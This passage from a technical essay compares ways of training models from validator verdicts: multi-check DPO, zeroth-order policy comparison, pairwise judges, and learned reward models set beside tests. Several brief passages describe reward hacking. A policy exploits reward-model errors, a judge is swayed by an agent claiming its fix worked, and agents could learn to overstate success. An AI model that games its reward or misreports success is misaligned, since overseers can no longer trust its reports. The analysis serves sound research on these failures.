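Majority voting looks like an attractive compromise, because it needs no weights and keeps more pairs. But it can contradict itself. Suppose three motions, A, B and C, have the following rankings on three checks:

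| Check | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | A | B | C |
| Foot sliding | B | C | A |
| Match to the text | C | A | B |

A majority vote among validators can produce cycles. For example, motion A might beat B on tracking and text, B might beat C on tracking and sliding, and C might beat A on sliding and text. Each motion wins one comparison by two votes to one and loses another, so none is best. No set of rewards can reproduce this cycle, and if DPO trains equally on all three pairs, its loss is smallest when it treats the motions alike. This wastes the comparisons but does no harm. The result is worse if the sampling happens to include only A–B and B–C, because the policy then learns that A is best and C is worst, and a different sample would have taught it something else. Weighted sums and strict priority can't produce cycles, and neither can requiring the winner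 to be better on every validator.

A more recent approach keeps the verdicts separate. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Digital Human Interactions to Physics-Based Humanoid Skills*, generate interactions between two humanoids, such as a handshake, and run 12 candidates per prompt through a simulator. Their system, DIGHT, builds a separate set of pairs for each of five criteria: tracking error, friction, floating above the ground, whether the right body parts touch, and contact quality. Each set has its own DPO loss, and training minimizes a weighted combination of the five. Within each of two groups, physical plausibility and contact, the larger current loss gets the larger weight. The researchers call this physics-decoupled DPO.

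The main results compare the same generator before training, after ordinary DPO and after a decoupled version of DPO with separate losses. The error in contact force fell from 577 newtons to 491 with ordinary DPO and 428 with the decoupled version. Foot sliding fell from 7.27 millimetres to 6.04 and 5.67, respectively. The motion matched the text at least as well as before. The decoupled version's advantage may partly reflect how ordinary DPO's single ranking weighed the same checks, rather than the separation itself, but the improvement appears on every measure in the comparison, and a second dataset shows the same pattern.

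Checks can still conflict when each has its own loss. If one motion tracked better and the other had less friction, the two losses would pull the same pair in opposite directions, and with equal weights the pulls would cancel at the start of training. Chen and colleagues avoid this for tracking, friction and floating by also requiring the winner to match the text better than the loser. Only one motion in a pair can match the text better, so the tracking and friction sets can't rank the same pair in opposite orders. This makes the physical losses compatible, but the match to the text is measured by a learned encoder, so a neural network can rule out any preference that the physical checks would otherwise support.

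## The case for comparing whole policies

A validator can also judge whole policies instead of single outputs. Two versions of a policy attempt the same tasks, the validator decides which did better overall, and training moves the policy towards that version.

When a validator compares whole policies, nobody has to work out which of a robot's thousand actions made it fall over, because the verdict covers the whole run. The validator's scores don't need a sensible scale, since the update uses only which policy did better. The method also needs no gradients. GRPO and DPO avoid differentiating the validator, but they still need the gradient of the policy's log-probabilities. Comparing whole policies only requires that both versions can run, so the policy may be a neural network, a prompt or an ordinary program.

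### A random step and its verdict

For a neural network with $d$ parameters, collected in $\theta$, the basic procedure is short:

1. Draw a random vector $v$ with one entry for each parameter.
2. Make a second policy with parameters $\theta + \mu v$, where $\mu$ is a small number that sets the size of the change.
3. Run both policies on the same tasks.
4. Obtain the validator's verdict, and set $s = +1$ if the changed policy won and $s = -1$ if it lost.
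5. Replace $\theta$ with $\theta + \alpha s v$, where $\alpha$ is the step size, and start again with a new $v$.

The last step uses a loss as well as a win. Over short distances the expected score $J$ behaves almost like a straight slope, so

$$J(\theta + \mu v) - J(\theta) \approx \mu\, \nabla J(\theta) \cdot v.$$

If the changed policy lost, moving along $v$ probably lowers the score, so the update goes in the opposite direction. Suppose there are two parameters, the true gradient is (3, 4), and the random draw is $v = (1, -1)$. The score changes by about $\mu(3 - 4) = -\mu$, so the changed policy loses and the update moves along (−1, 1), which raises the score. This update is a poor approximation to (3, 4), but the average over many draws points along the gradient.

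Methods of this kind are called zeroth-order because they use a function's values, or comparisons between values, but not its derivatives. *Zeroth-Order Optimization Meets Human Feedback* (Tang, Rybin and Chang, 2023) extends the idea from pairs to rankings. Its algorithm ranks several randomly changed versions of the policy, converts the ranking into pairwise comparisons and averages the directions they suggest. A full ranking of ten policies contains 45 comparisons, but these carry less information than 45 independent ones because they share policies. The method suits a validator that scores each policy separately, since ten evaluations produce the whole ranking. To choose the step size, the algorithm tries several steps along the estimated direction, ranks the results together with the unchanged policy, and keeps the best.

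Their proof assumes that the ranking is never wrong. Real rankings are sometimes wrong, because a score on a finite set of tasks is partly luck. Suppose one policy would pass 50% of all possible tasks and the other 51%. If each ran on its own random tasks, it would take about 20,000 tasks per policy for the true difference to reach twice the standard error of its estimate. If both ran on the same tasks, two nearly identical policies would mostly pass and fail the same ones. If their results differed on only 5% of tasks, about 2,000 tasks would be enough.

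Training can work with much less certainty than that. If verdicts are right 60% of the time, regardless of the direction drawn, average progress per step is a fifth of what it would be with perfect verdicts. But $\mu$ still has to be chosen carefully, because the validator can't tell the two policies apart if the change is tiny, and the straight-line approximation becomes unreliable if it is large.

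### Recovering the size of the difference, or only its sign

A verdict shows which policy did better but not by how much. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) estimates the size of the difference from how often evaluators disagree. Its method, ZPG, assumes a known link function $F$, which converts the difference in reward between two trajectories into the probability that an evaluator prefers the first. In the Bradley–Terry model, $F$ is the logistic function. Several evaluators judge each pair of trajectories, and ZPG applies the inverse of $F$ to the share of votes to estimate the reward difference. If 73 out of 100 evaluators prefer one trajectory, Bradley–Terry implies a difference of about 1. ZPG averages these differences over many pairs and takes a step along $v$ proportional to the average.

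One of their motives was that DPO's derivation fails when the environment adds its own randomness, as gusty wind does for a robot. A good trajectory may then be due more to luck than to the policy. Text generation doesn't have this problem, since the next state is just the text so far plus the chosen token.

*Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2026) dropped the assumption that the link function is known. The method is essentially the five-step procedure above, with a majority vote over several comparisons in step 4. It assumes that better trajectories are more likely to win, but doesn't require knowing how much more likely.

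The sign-only method suits a deterministic validator better than ZPG does. Such a validator's verdicts are unanimous, and under Bradley–Terry unanimous verdicts imply an infinite difference, as they do in DPO. ZPG trims the share of votes to keep the difference finite, but then only the sign contains any information. If the validator gives meaningful graded scores, there is no reason to reconstruct the difference from votes, because a program can subtract one average score from the other. ZPG therefore makes most sense with noisy judges, such as people.

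Both methods assume that $J$ is smooth, meaning its gradient doesn't change abruptly, and that $F$ strictly increases with the reward difference. ZPG also requires the inverse of $F$ not to be too steep. Sign-SZPO requires that $F$ treats the two sides symmetrically, is smooth, and has a positive slope at zero. A deterministic validator doesn't quite meet these conditions because its link function is a step from 0 to 1, although smooth curves can approximate a step arbitrarily closely.

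The guarantees concern how close training gets to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero and small changes no longer help. Such a point need not be the best policy. Let $T$ be the number of updates and $H$ the length of a trajectory. For ZPG, with $N$ trajectory pairs per update and $M$ verdicts on each pair, the bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J\|^2 \lesssim \frac{Hd}{T} + \frac{d^2}{\sqrt{M}} + \frac{H d^{3/2}}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

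For Sign-SZPO, with $N$ verdicts per update, each comparing the average results of two batches of $D$ trajectories, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla J\| \lesssim \sqrt{d}\left( \sqrt{\frac{H}{T}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{F'(0)}\, N^{1/4}} + \frac{\sqrt{H}}{D^{1/4}} \right).$$

$F'(0)$ measures how sharply the judge distinguishes nearly equal candidates. To see how the cost grows with the size of the network, fix the gradient one wants to reach and solve each bound for the quantities that training has to supply:

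| Needed in the bound | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | $d$ | $d$ |
| Verdicts | $d^8$ | $d^3$ |
| Trajectories | $d^4$ | $d^5$ |

Doubling the number of parameters thus multiplies the verdicts by 256 for ZPG and by 8 for Sign-SZPO, which is a large advantage for Sign-SZPO when the judges are human. With a programmatic validator, verdicts often take little compute and trajectories take a lot. Sign-SZPO has the worse bound on trajectories, because doubling the parameters multiplies them by 32, compared with 16 for ZPG. These are worst-case upper limits, so they don't predict what a particular task will need. Still, even the number of updates grows in proportion to $d$, and going from a network with 6,000 parameters to a language model with a billion would multiply it by about 170,000.

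### When the better policy loses most comparisons

Collecting more verdicts doesn't always help identify the better policy. Zhang and Ying construct a case in which the policy with the higher average reward loses most of its comparisons. One policy always receives a reward of 1. The other receives 2 with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise has a 20% chance of receiving 5 and an 80% chance of receiving 0. Its average reward is $1 + \varepsilon$, but it wins a comparison only when it receives 2 or 5, which has probability $0.2 + 0.8\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, its average reward is 10% higher, yet it loses 72% of comparisons. Taking a majority vote over more pairs makes choosing the worse policy more likely.

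The remedy is to compare averages over large batches of runs, which is what $D$ controls in the bound. People can hardly compare the average quality of two sets of 500 trajectories, but a program that scores each run can do it easily, which gives graded validators an advantage over human or language-model judges. The problem doesn't arise with pass-or-fail checks on shared tasks, because one policy's wins minus its losses equals the difference in the number of passes.

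### How much one verdict is worth

The main objection to comparing whole policies is that it yields little information for the amount of evaluation it requires. If two policies each attempt 500 tasks, a validator produces 1,000 scores, and this method reduces them to a single "better" or "worse". GRPO would use every score to adjust the probability of a particular output.

Zhang and Ying's experiments show that single verdicts can go surprisingly far. They trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with a policy network of about 6,000 parameters that had first learned to imitate an expert. Each update compared just one trajectory from the current policy with one from the changed policy. The verdict was a majority vote of 101 simulated judges, which favoured the trajectory with more task reward according to either a logistic or a linear link function. Training lasted 1,000 updates,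 so Sign-SZPO received 1,000 one-bit verdicts in total. The average returns of the final policies were:

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Keep the winner | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| DPO with fresh pairs | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
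| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

ZPG, which assumed a logistic link throughout, did slightly better when that assumption was correct and worse when it wasn't. "Keep the winner" is a simple evolution strategy that adopts the changed policy if it wins and otherwise keeps the current one. It did far worse than Sign-SZPO, which also learns from losses by stepping in the opposite direction. Sign-SZPO also benefited somewhat from its optimizer, AdamW, which combines directions from earlier updates.

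The reward-model result is less persuasive than it looks. That method had to use half of its trajectories to train the reward model, and those all came from the initial policy, so the reward model's training data covered little of what the policy did later. The final policy scored worse than the initial one. Reward models can do better than this with new comparisons during training. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this way.

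Zhang and Ying also acknowledge that these environments are nearly deterministic, which makes one trajectory a good guide to a policy. On CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, training improved faster per update with 4, 16 or 64 runs than with one. This doesn't show that the larger numbers are better when the total number of runs is fixed. In the 2024 experiments with ZPG, an agent moved around a grid of 25 squares where disturbances reversed 40% of its actions. Each update used 1,000 pairs of trajectories and 1,000 simulated evaluators per pair, or a million verdicts, to train a policy with 100 parameters. ZPG's final return was 1.94 ± 0.09, against 1.80 ± 0.09 for a reward model with PPO. Zhang and Ying list the need for so many online queries as a limitation.

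For large networks, they answer the objection by arguing that the bounds are pessimistic. Fine-tuning may only need to change a model in relatively few directions, so the effective number of parameters can be much smaller than $d$. They cite MeZO, a 2023 method that fine-tunes language models without backpropagation and achieves competitive results. However, MeZO can calculate the loss itself at each point, which is much more informative than one bit. Its success makes zeroth-order training of language models plausible, but provides little evidence about training them on signs alone.

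*Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly what is lost with a single verdict. It defines the best policy as one that no other policy beats on average, which makes sense even when preferences form cycles. But the comparisons are between single steps. A function called a preference margin specifies how strongly one action in one situation is preferable to another action in another situation.

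Their algorithm, Hedged Policy Iteration, runs the current policy and compares each step with other steps from the same policy's runs. The average margin serves as the reward for that step. The algorithm estimates the total future reward of each action and shifts probability towards actions with higher totals. At the end it returns a policy that reproduces the average behaviour of all the rounds. For finite problems, with exact calculations and some conditions on how the environment mixes, Colaço Carr and colleagues prove that the largest margin by which any opponent can beat this policy shrinks like $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. Policies that depend only on the current state are sufficient, so the agent doesn't have to remember its history.

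The researchers tested the algorithm on 13 simulated robotics tasks of up to 2,048 steps. They compared it with an earlier method, self-play preference optimization (SPPO), which receives its preference signal only at the end of a run. In eleven tasks the validator was a program, since the margin was the difference in ordinary task reward. A version of the new algorithm with limited update sizes learned significantly faster than SPPO on seven of these and slower on one. It was also faster on both tasks with cyclic preferences. When the researchers averaged the preferences over more steps, moving their method gradually towards SPPO, results got worse in most environments. Comparing whole runs avoids having to assign credit to single steps, but it therefore gives worse results, at least on long tasks where a validator could have judged the steps.

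In an ablation, Colaço Carr and colleagues replaced the true preferences with an ensemble of three learned preference models, trained on 100,000 comparisons drawn from 500 trajectories. The limited-update version was again significantly faster than SPPO on seven of the eleven standard tasks and slower on one, and the basic version was faster on eight and slower on one. Both were faster on the two cyclic tasks. The benefit of step-by-step comparison therefore doesn't depend on an exact validator. But the ablation only compares algorithms, so it doesn't measure how much performance is lost by replacing true preferences with learned ones. The 500 trajectories also came from runs trained on the true preferences or rewards, so they included competent behaviour that a developer without a validator would have to find elsewhere.

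### Policies made of prompts or code

When the policy is a prompt or a program, there are no parameters to change at random, so a language model writes the change, often after reading what went wrong. Each verdict is more valuable because an informed edit is much more likely to help than a random change to billions of parameters. But an edit has no opposite, so if the edited version loses, the system keeps the parent and the verdict gives no direction for the next attempt.

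GEPA improves prompts in this way, and ADRS and ShinkaEvolve improve programs. All three normally use a numerical score to decide whether to keep a change. Liu and colleagues replaced that score with the pairwise gate mentioned earlier, in which a frozen model compares the changed version with its parent. This validator is a language model, not a program, and is meant to avoid the need to design a score where labelled examples are expensive.

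They propose two variants. Adaptive Focus changes only the accept-or-reject decision and still uses labelled validation examples to choose the parent, which is the version to modify next. Every ten rounds, an extra language model call determines whether the judge assesses the answer's accuracy alone, both accuracy and reasoning, or overall quality. Soft Elo also removes the labelled scores from the choice of parent. Each version has a rating like a chess player's, starting at 1600. The judge compares each new version with its parent and three random members of the pool on three examples, giving 12 verdicts, and versions with higher ratings are more likely to become parents. Elo ratings follow the Bradley–Terry formula in different units, so each version has a hidden reward, but no network is trained to predict it for new versions.

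In the prompt experiments, the researchers tested five model configurations on four tasks. Adaptive Focus beat the version of GEPA with full rewards in 17 of the 20 combinations, and its average score across all 20 was about three percentage points higher. Soft Elo won 12, tied one and lost seven, with an average difference of less than one point. The researchers' headline claim is that a pairwise method matched or beat GEPA in all 20, but they used test scores to pick the best of six variants for each combination, which biases the comparison in the method's favor.

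The individual results are also noisy. The test sets contained 30 to 50 examples, and when the researchers repeated Soft Elo on one question-answering task with three random seeds, the scores ranged from 57.6% to 68.4%. The runs still used some rewards. In GEPA, the judge saw a new prompt only after the system had checked it on a small sample, and the reported scores came from whichever version did best on labelled validation data. The results for Adaptive Focus are encouraging, but they are stronger evidence that a judge can supplement a few labels than that it can replace them.

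The experiments on code support the same conclusion. They covered five combinations of system and task, each with two judges. With no reward signal, the pairwise gate beat the full-reward baseline in four of the ten comparisons and lost in six. On a transaction-scheduling task it scored 7% and 14% lower. When the ordinary evaluator still chose the parents and the judge only added a gate, the combination won six, tied one and lost three. Its clearest gains were on packing circles into a space, where the total radius rose from 1.92 to 2.25 in one system and from 1.79 to 2.26 in the other when the same model served as agent and judge. A short program can compute that total exactly, so these results support adding a judge to a programmatic validator rather than removing the validator.

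The judge also adds computation. In the prompt experiments, Liu and colleagues estimate that Adaptive Focus needs about 1.7 times as many model calls as the baseline, and Soft Elo about 2.4 times. Running time should increase by less than these ratios, because each verdict is a single token. Whether the extra calls are worthwhile depends on what the labels would have cost, and the saving is small for tasks that already have a test suite or a simulator.

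## The case for a learned reward model, alone or beside a validator

A learned reward model may add little on a task with a good test suite, but most tasks don't have one. For example, no program can check whether a reply to an angry customer is tactful. For goals like this, the realistic options are a learned reward model or a frozen language model acting as a judge.

Supporters also make the more contested claim that a reward model is useful even where a validator exists. Validators often give many candidates the same verdict, whereas a continuous score can rank two failing programs or two passing ones. Running the validator can also be slow or impossible. A reward model can score a bug fix from its text alone, but testing the fix in a real software project requires rebuilding the project with the right version of every dependency, and the project may have no test for that bug.

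Validators also reject good work. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested several checkers on 750 mathematics answers that are hard to compare automatically. One rule-based checker accepted only 10% of the correct answers, while another accepted 68% of them and no wrong ones. A learned reward model accepted 92% of the correct answers at a low threshold, but it also accepted 46% of the wrong ones. At its best threshold, it classified 76% of all answers correctly, compared with 84% for the better rule-based checker. A developer could therefore fix much of the problem of rejected correct answers by writing a better checker.

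### Learning to check before learning to generate

The main theoretical argument for reward models starts from the observation that fitting a reward model and then running reinforcement learning usually works better than training the policy on the same preference pairs with DPO. This is surprising because, as Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) point out in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a reward model can't contain more information about the preferences than the data it was fitted to. Sampling new outputs from the policy doesn't add any either, since nobody labels them.

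In an idealized setting, training a policy directly on preferences should give the same result as fitting a reward model to them and then running reinforcement learning on that model. As in the derivation of DPO, any policy corresponds to a reward based on its own log-probabilities. If the reward model can represent these rewards and no others, the reward that best fits the preferences corresponds to the policy that direct training would find, and reinforcement learning on that reward produces the same policy. Swamy and colleagues prove this equivalence, with and without a reference policy, assuming that training always finds the exact optimum.

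Their explanation for the difference in practice is that checking is often simpler than generating, and neural networks need fewer examples to learn simple functions. For example, if each prompt is a large number and the preferred output is a correct pair of factors, the short rule "multiply the factors and compare" explains every preference. A reward model could learn this rule from a modest amount of data, while a policy trained directly on the preferences would have to learn to factor numbers. Reinforcement learning then uses computation instead of further labels to find outputs that satisfy the rule. The two-stage method therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all policies.

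A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tests this on summarization by comparing ordinary DPO with online DPO. Both used the DPO loss, the same preference data and the same 1.4-billion-parameter starting model. For online DPO, a reward model ranked 25 new summaries per prompt, and the best and worst formed a pair. GPT-4o then compared the trained models' summaries with human-written ones. Ordinary DPO won 49.7% of the comparisons, or 52.2% after a second pass through the data. Online DPO won 56.1% from the same starting model, and 59.3% when it started from the DPO-trained model.

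If the explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is no easier than generating. The researchers tested this in two ways. With two-word summaries, online DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. They also replaced the preferences with ROUGE-L, a formula that measures word overlap with a hidden reference summary. A reward model can learn this formula only by learning what the hidden summaries say, and anyone who knew that could write a perfect summary. Online DPO scored 0.352 on this test and ordinary DPO scored 0.354. A further pass of ordinary DPO reached 0.358, so online DPO's lack of improvement wasn't due to a ceiling on the score.

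These results support the explanation, but they give less support to reward models when a validator already exists, because the argument concerns a fixed set of preferences. A validator can label new outputs as the policy produces them, so the policy can train online without a reward model. The argument then favours repeated sampling and checking over a single round of DPO on old pairs, whichever judge supplies the labels.

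Many validators are also simple only because they use information that a reward model lacks. Checking a mathematical answer against an answer key is trivial, but judging it without the key can require solving the problem. A reward model trained on such verdicts may be closer to the ROUGE-L case than to ordinary summarization.

A reward model could still help in two ways. Swamy and colleagues note that their argument also covers reward models trained on pass-or-fail labels, which matters if the validator is too slow to run on every output or works only on some tasks. The reward model could also correct the validator's mistakes. Losing information about the tests' verdicts matters little where those verdicts are wrong. A single test suite may be badly written, but a network trained on thousands of suites, and on a great deal of code before that, may learn what correct fixes have in common.

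### The same tests, with and without a reward model

In *ACECODER*, Zeng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) provide a fairly direct comparison. They had one language model write about 20 tests for each programming question and used a stronger model to filter out bad tests, which left 87,000 questions with about 16 tests each. They then sampled 16 programs per question and built pairs from the pass rates. The winner had to pass more than 80% of the tests and beat the loser's pass rate by more than 40 percentage points. The loser had to pass at least one test, since many programs that failed every test did so because of a small syntax error or a missing package. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model on the roughly 300,000 pairs that met these conditions.

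The researchers then ran reinforcement learning from three starting models, once with this reward model and once with the tests themselves. The direct reward was 1 if a program passed every test and 0 otherwise. The average scores on coding benchmarks were:

| Starting model | Before | Reward model | Tests directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 49.6 | 51.5 | 50.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Base | 44.4 | 49.1 | 52.3 |
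| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct | 55.2 | 55.3 | 55.9 |

Two of the three differences are below one point and could easily be noise. The third, on the base model, is large and favours the tests. On one benchmark, the reward model lowered the base model's score from 45.8 to 41.9, while the tests raised it to 48.6. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the policy exploited the reward model's errors. The choice of training pairs may also have contributed, since they included no program that failed every test and came from an instruction-tuned model rather than the base model. The tests did well even though the reward computed directly from them discarded the pass rates that had been used to help build the pairs.

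The reward model was much more useful for choosing among finished programs. When it picked the best of 16 programs from Llama-3.1-8B, the average score rose from 40.9 to 47.7, without running any tests at that point. General-purpose reward models were far weaker. The best of three reached 42.5, and another made the results worse. A reward model for code therefore seems to need labels that come from running code, so developing one still requires a validator.

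### SWE-RM: adding a learned score to the tests

*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for using a reward model alongside tests. Its task is harder than writing a single function. An agent receives a report of a bug in a real software project, searches the code, edits files, runs commands and submits a patch. The main benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 such tasks that people have checked.

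SWE-RM is a language model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time. It reads an agent's trajectory, the whole record of its work, and predicts one token, YES if the patch solves the problem and NO if it doesn't. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. For training, the researchers collected more than 400,000 trajectories, of which about 100,000 were usable, and labelled them by running the projects' tests. They dropped tasks that no trajectory had solved, since their tests were often unfair. SWE-RM can judge a patch without running it, but it learned to do so from a validator's labels.

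SWE-RM, choosing from 32 attempts per task, raised the share of tasks one agent solved from 51.6% to 62.0%, and the share a stronger agent solved from 67.0% to 74.6%. The best selector based on model-written tests reached 54.6% and 67.6% on the same two agents.

For reinforcement learning, Shum and colleagues added SWE-RM's score, $s$, which lies between 0 and 1, to a reward based on the tests:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 + s & \text{if the patch passes the tests,} \\ s & \text{if the agent finishes but the patch fails,} \\ -0.5 + s & \text{if the agent does not finish.} \end{cases}$$

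A failing patch can't score higher than a passing one, but an unfinished attempt can outscore a finished one that failed, for example if $s$ is 0.9 for the unfinished attempt and 0.2 for the failed one.

The policy trained on this combined reward solved 54.8% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the tests alone. With only the tests, it improved slowly at first and levelled off early. With only SWE-RM's score, it improved faster at the start but did less well later, probably because the score's errors began to matter more. The researchers also tested the trained policies on four other benchmarks:

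| Reward in training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and SWE-RM | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| A poorly calibrated reward model | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

A difference of three points on SWE-bench Verified is only 15 tasks and could partly be luck, but the combined reward also came first on all four other benchmarks. SWE-RM alone did about as well as the tests alone, which is impressive for a model that never runs the code, but the result also reflects the quality of the tests. Shum and colleagues describe many of the tests in their training data as noisy or incomplete, and a reward model would probably add less to better tests.

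The combined formula keeps passes ranked above failures, but training can still reinforce a failure. Suppose an agent makes 16 attempts. One passes with $s = 0.1$, one fails with $s = 0.9$, and the other 14 fail with $s = 0.1$. The method used here computes advantages as GRPO does, so the passing attempt gets about +3.0, the failure that SWE-RM scored highly gets +2.3, and the rest get −0.4. With the tests alone, every failure would get −0.26. Reinforcing the high-scoring failure is useful if the patch was nearly correct, but if the score is wrong, the policy learns from a mistake almost as strongly as from the success.

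### Equally good at choosing, but not at training

The row for the poorly calibrated reward model shows how badly a learned reward can go wrong, and the usual way of evaluating reward models may not detect this failure. In an early experiment, Shum and colleagues trained two reward models, A and B, on 20,000 trajectories each. When the models were used to choose the best of several attempts, A improved the agent's results by 4.7 percentage points and B by 4.5. When they were used as rewards for reinforcement learning, A improved the agent steadily, while B made training unstable and eventually caused it to collapse.

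Choosing the best attempt depends only on which one comes top, but reinforcement learning uses every score. Suppose an agent makes two successful attempts and two failed ones:

| Reward model | Success 1 | Success 2 | Failure 1 | Failure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Both models choose a successful attempt. But B's average score is 0.6, so GRPO would make the second success less likely and the first failure more likely.

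The standard measure of this ability is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. One minus AUC is the selection error, the chance of preferring the worse of two candidates. In the example, A's selection error is zero and B's is 50%. The real A and B differed by 0.095 in AUC. Even the finished SWE-RM had a selection error of about 22% on one agent's attempts and 23% on another's. These figures come from pooling attempts at all 500 tasks, so a model could do fairly well just by recognizing which tasks are easy. That wouldn't help in GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task.

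The other difference was calibration. If a reward model is well calibrated, about 90% of the attempts it scores at 0.9 succeed. A's average calibration error was about a third of B's. A calibrated score doesn't always give the same update, on average, as the true labels would, although Shum and colleagues argue that it does. If 30% of attempts succeed, a model that scores every attempt at 0.3 is perfectly calibrated, yet the policy learns nothing from it. GRPO also cancels any error that shifts or stretches all the scores in a group equally. Calibration matters more in the combined reward, where the size of $s$ is weighed against the fixed bonus for passing.

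The experiment doesn't show which weakness made B fail, because B was worse at both discrimination and calibration. The training data also differed. A's had two successes for every failure and came from several agents and collections of tasks, while B's had one success for every four failures and came from a single collection and an agent other than the one in training. Before training with a reward model, a developer should therefore check not only its best-of-k results but also how well it ranks successes above failures on the same task, using attempts from the policy it will train.

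### Judges that make different mistakes

Tests and reward models can complement each other even when neither is better overall. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared them as ways of choosing among 26 patches for each task in SWE-bench Verified. The agent solved 34.4% of tasks with one attempt, and at least one of the 26 patches was correct for 64.4%. Choosing with tests solved 43.7% of tasks, choosing with a reward model solved 42.8%, and combining the two solved 51.0%.

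This comparison used the project's existing tests, which check that a patch hasn't broken anything, and new tests written by a second agent. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the new tests could tell the best correct patches from the best incorrect ones. On a few problems, up to 10% of the tests passed incorrect patches and failed correct ones.

The learned judge had a different weakness. Its input included the agent's reasoning and actions as well as the patch, and when the researchers trained it on patches alone, its result fell from 42.8% to 37.6%. In one case it accepted an incorrect patch while giving most attention to passages where the agent said its fix worked.

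To combine the two, Jain and colleagues first kept the patches with the highest learned scores, then chose the one that passed the most tests, using the learned score to break ties. A low learned score could therefore rule out a patch that did well on the tests. This first step helped a little (the result without it was 49.8%), perhaps because it removed bad patches that would have done well on harmful tests.

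The veto is riskier in training. The patches in this experiment came from an agent that had never trained against the judge. An agent trained against it could learn to announce success more confidently, because the judge would reward that. This is one reason to let the validator decide which patches pass and which fail, and to use the learned score only within each group.

### Normalizing scores within each verdict

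HERO, the method that Tao and colleagues propose, does this for mathematics. A rule-based checker first divides the answers to a prompt into correct and incorrect ones. Within each group, the method rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Calling the rescaled score $u$, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 - \beta + 2\beta u & \text{if the checker accepts the answer,} \\ -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if it rejects the answer.} \end{cases}$$

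With $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, accepted answers get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, and rejected ones get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05. In the earlier example with 16 attempts, the failed attempt that the reward model scored highly would get an advantage of about +0.1 instead of +2.3, and the successful attempt would get +3.9.

The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on problems whose answers were easy to check, hard to check, or a mixture. The table gives average scores on easy-to-check benchmarks, followed by those on hard-to-check ones:

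| Training problems | Reward model alone | Checker alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to check | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO has the highest average in every row, as it did with a second, weaker starting model. Its lead is smallest where the checker is least useful. The reward model's results after hard and mixed training are identical on all four easy-to-check benchmarks, which looks like a copying error, so the exact margins in those rows may be unreliable.

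How the scores were combined mattered a great deal. Tao and colleagues also tried a plain weighted sum of the two rewards, with three different weights. It scored between 55.9 and 58.7 on the easy-to-check benchmarks, at best barely beating the checker alone. Using a reward model about ten times larger made little difference to HERO. Distinguishing among the rejected answers helped more than distinguishing among the accepted ones, as one might expect on difficult problems, where most answers are wrong.

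However, the narrow range that $\alpha$ sets for rejected answers limits the reward model's influence only when some answers pass. If all eight answers to a prompt fail, the standard GRPO formula divides by the group's small standard deviation and enlarges the differences again. An answer with 0.05 among seven with −0.05 gets an advantage of +2.6, the same as a single correct answer among eight would get from the checker alone. In those groups the policy learns entirely from the reward model, at full strength.

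HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. The published formula multiplies every reward in a group by the same weight, but the same division by the standard deviation would cancel that weight. Tao and colleagues report that the weighting improved results, so their implementation presumably applies it differently.

HERO also inherits the checker's mistakes. If the checker rejects a correct answer because of its format, the reward model can rank it at the top of the rejected group, but never above an answer that the checker accepted.

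### Comparing only attempts with the same outcome

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces Behavioral Self-Rewarding (BSR), which similarly gives the tests priority but has the policy judge its own attempts instead of training a separate reward model. Because this judge changes as the policy trains, it isn't quite a validator either.

For each software task, the policy makes eight attempts, and tests divide them into passes and failures. In the main version, the policy then compares pairs of failed attempts, decides which made more progress towards a fix, and rates its preference as slight, clear or strong. It sees each attempt's actions and results but not its reasoning, so confident commentary can't sway it as easily. If all eight attempts fail, the method makes 20 comparisons instead of the 28 needed to cover every pair.

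A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these comparisons gives each attempt a score for that task alone. The method ignores scores close to the average and converts the rest into a number $q$ between −1 and 1. The final reward is

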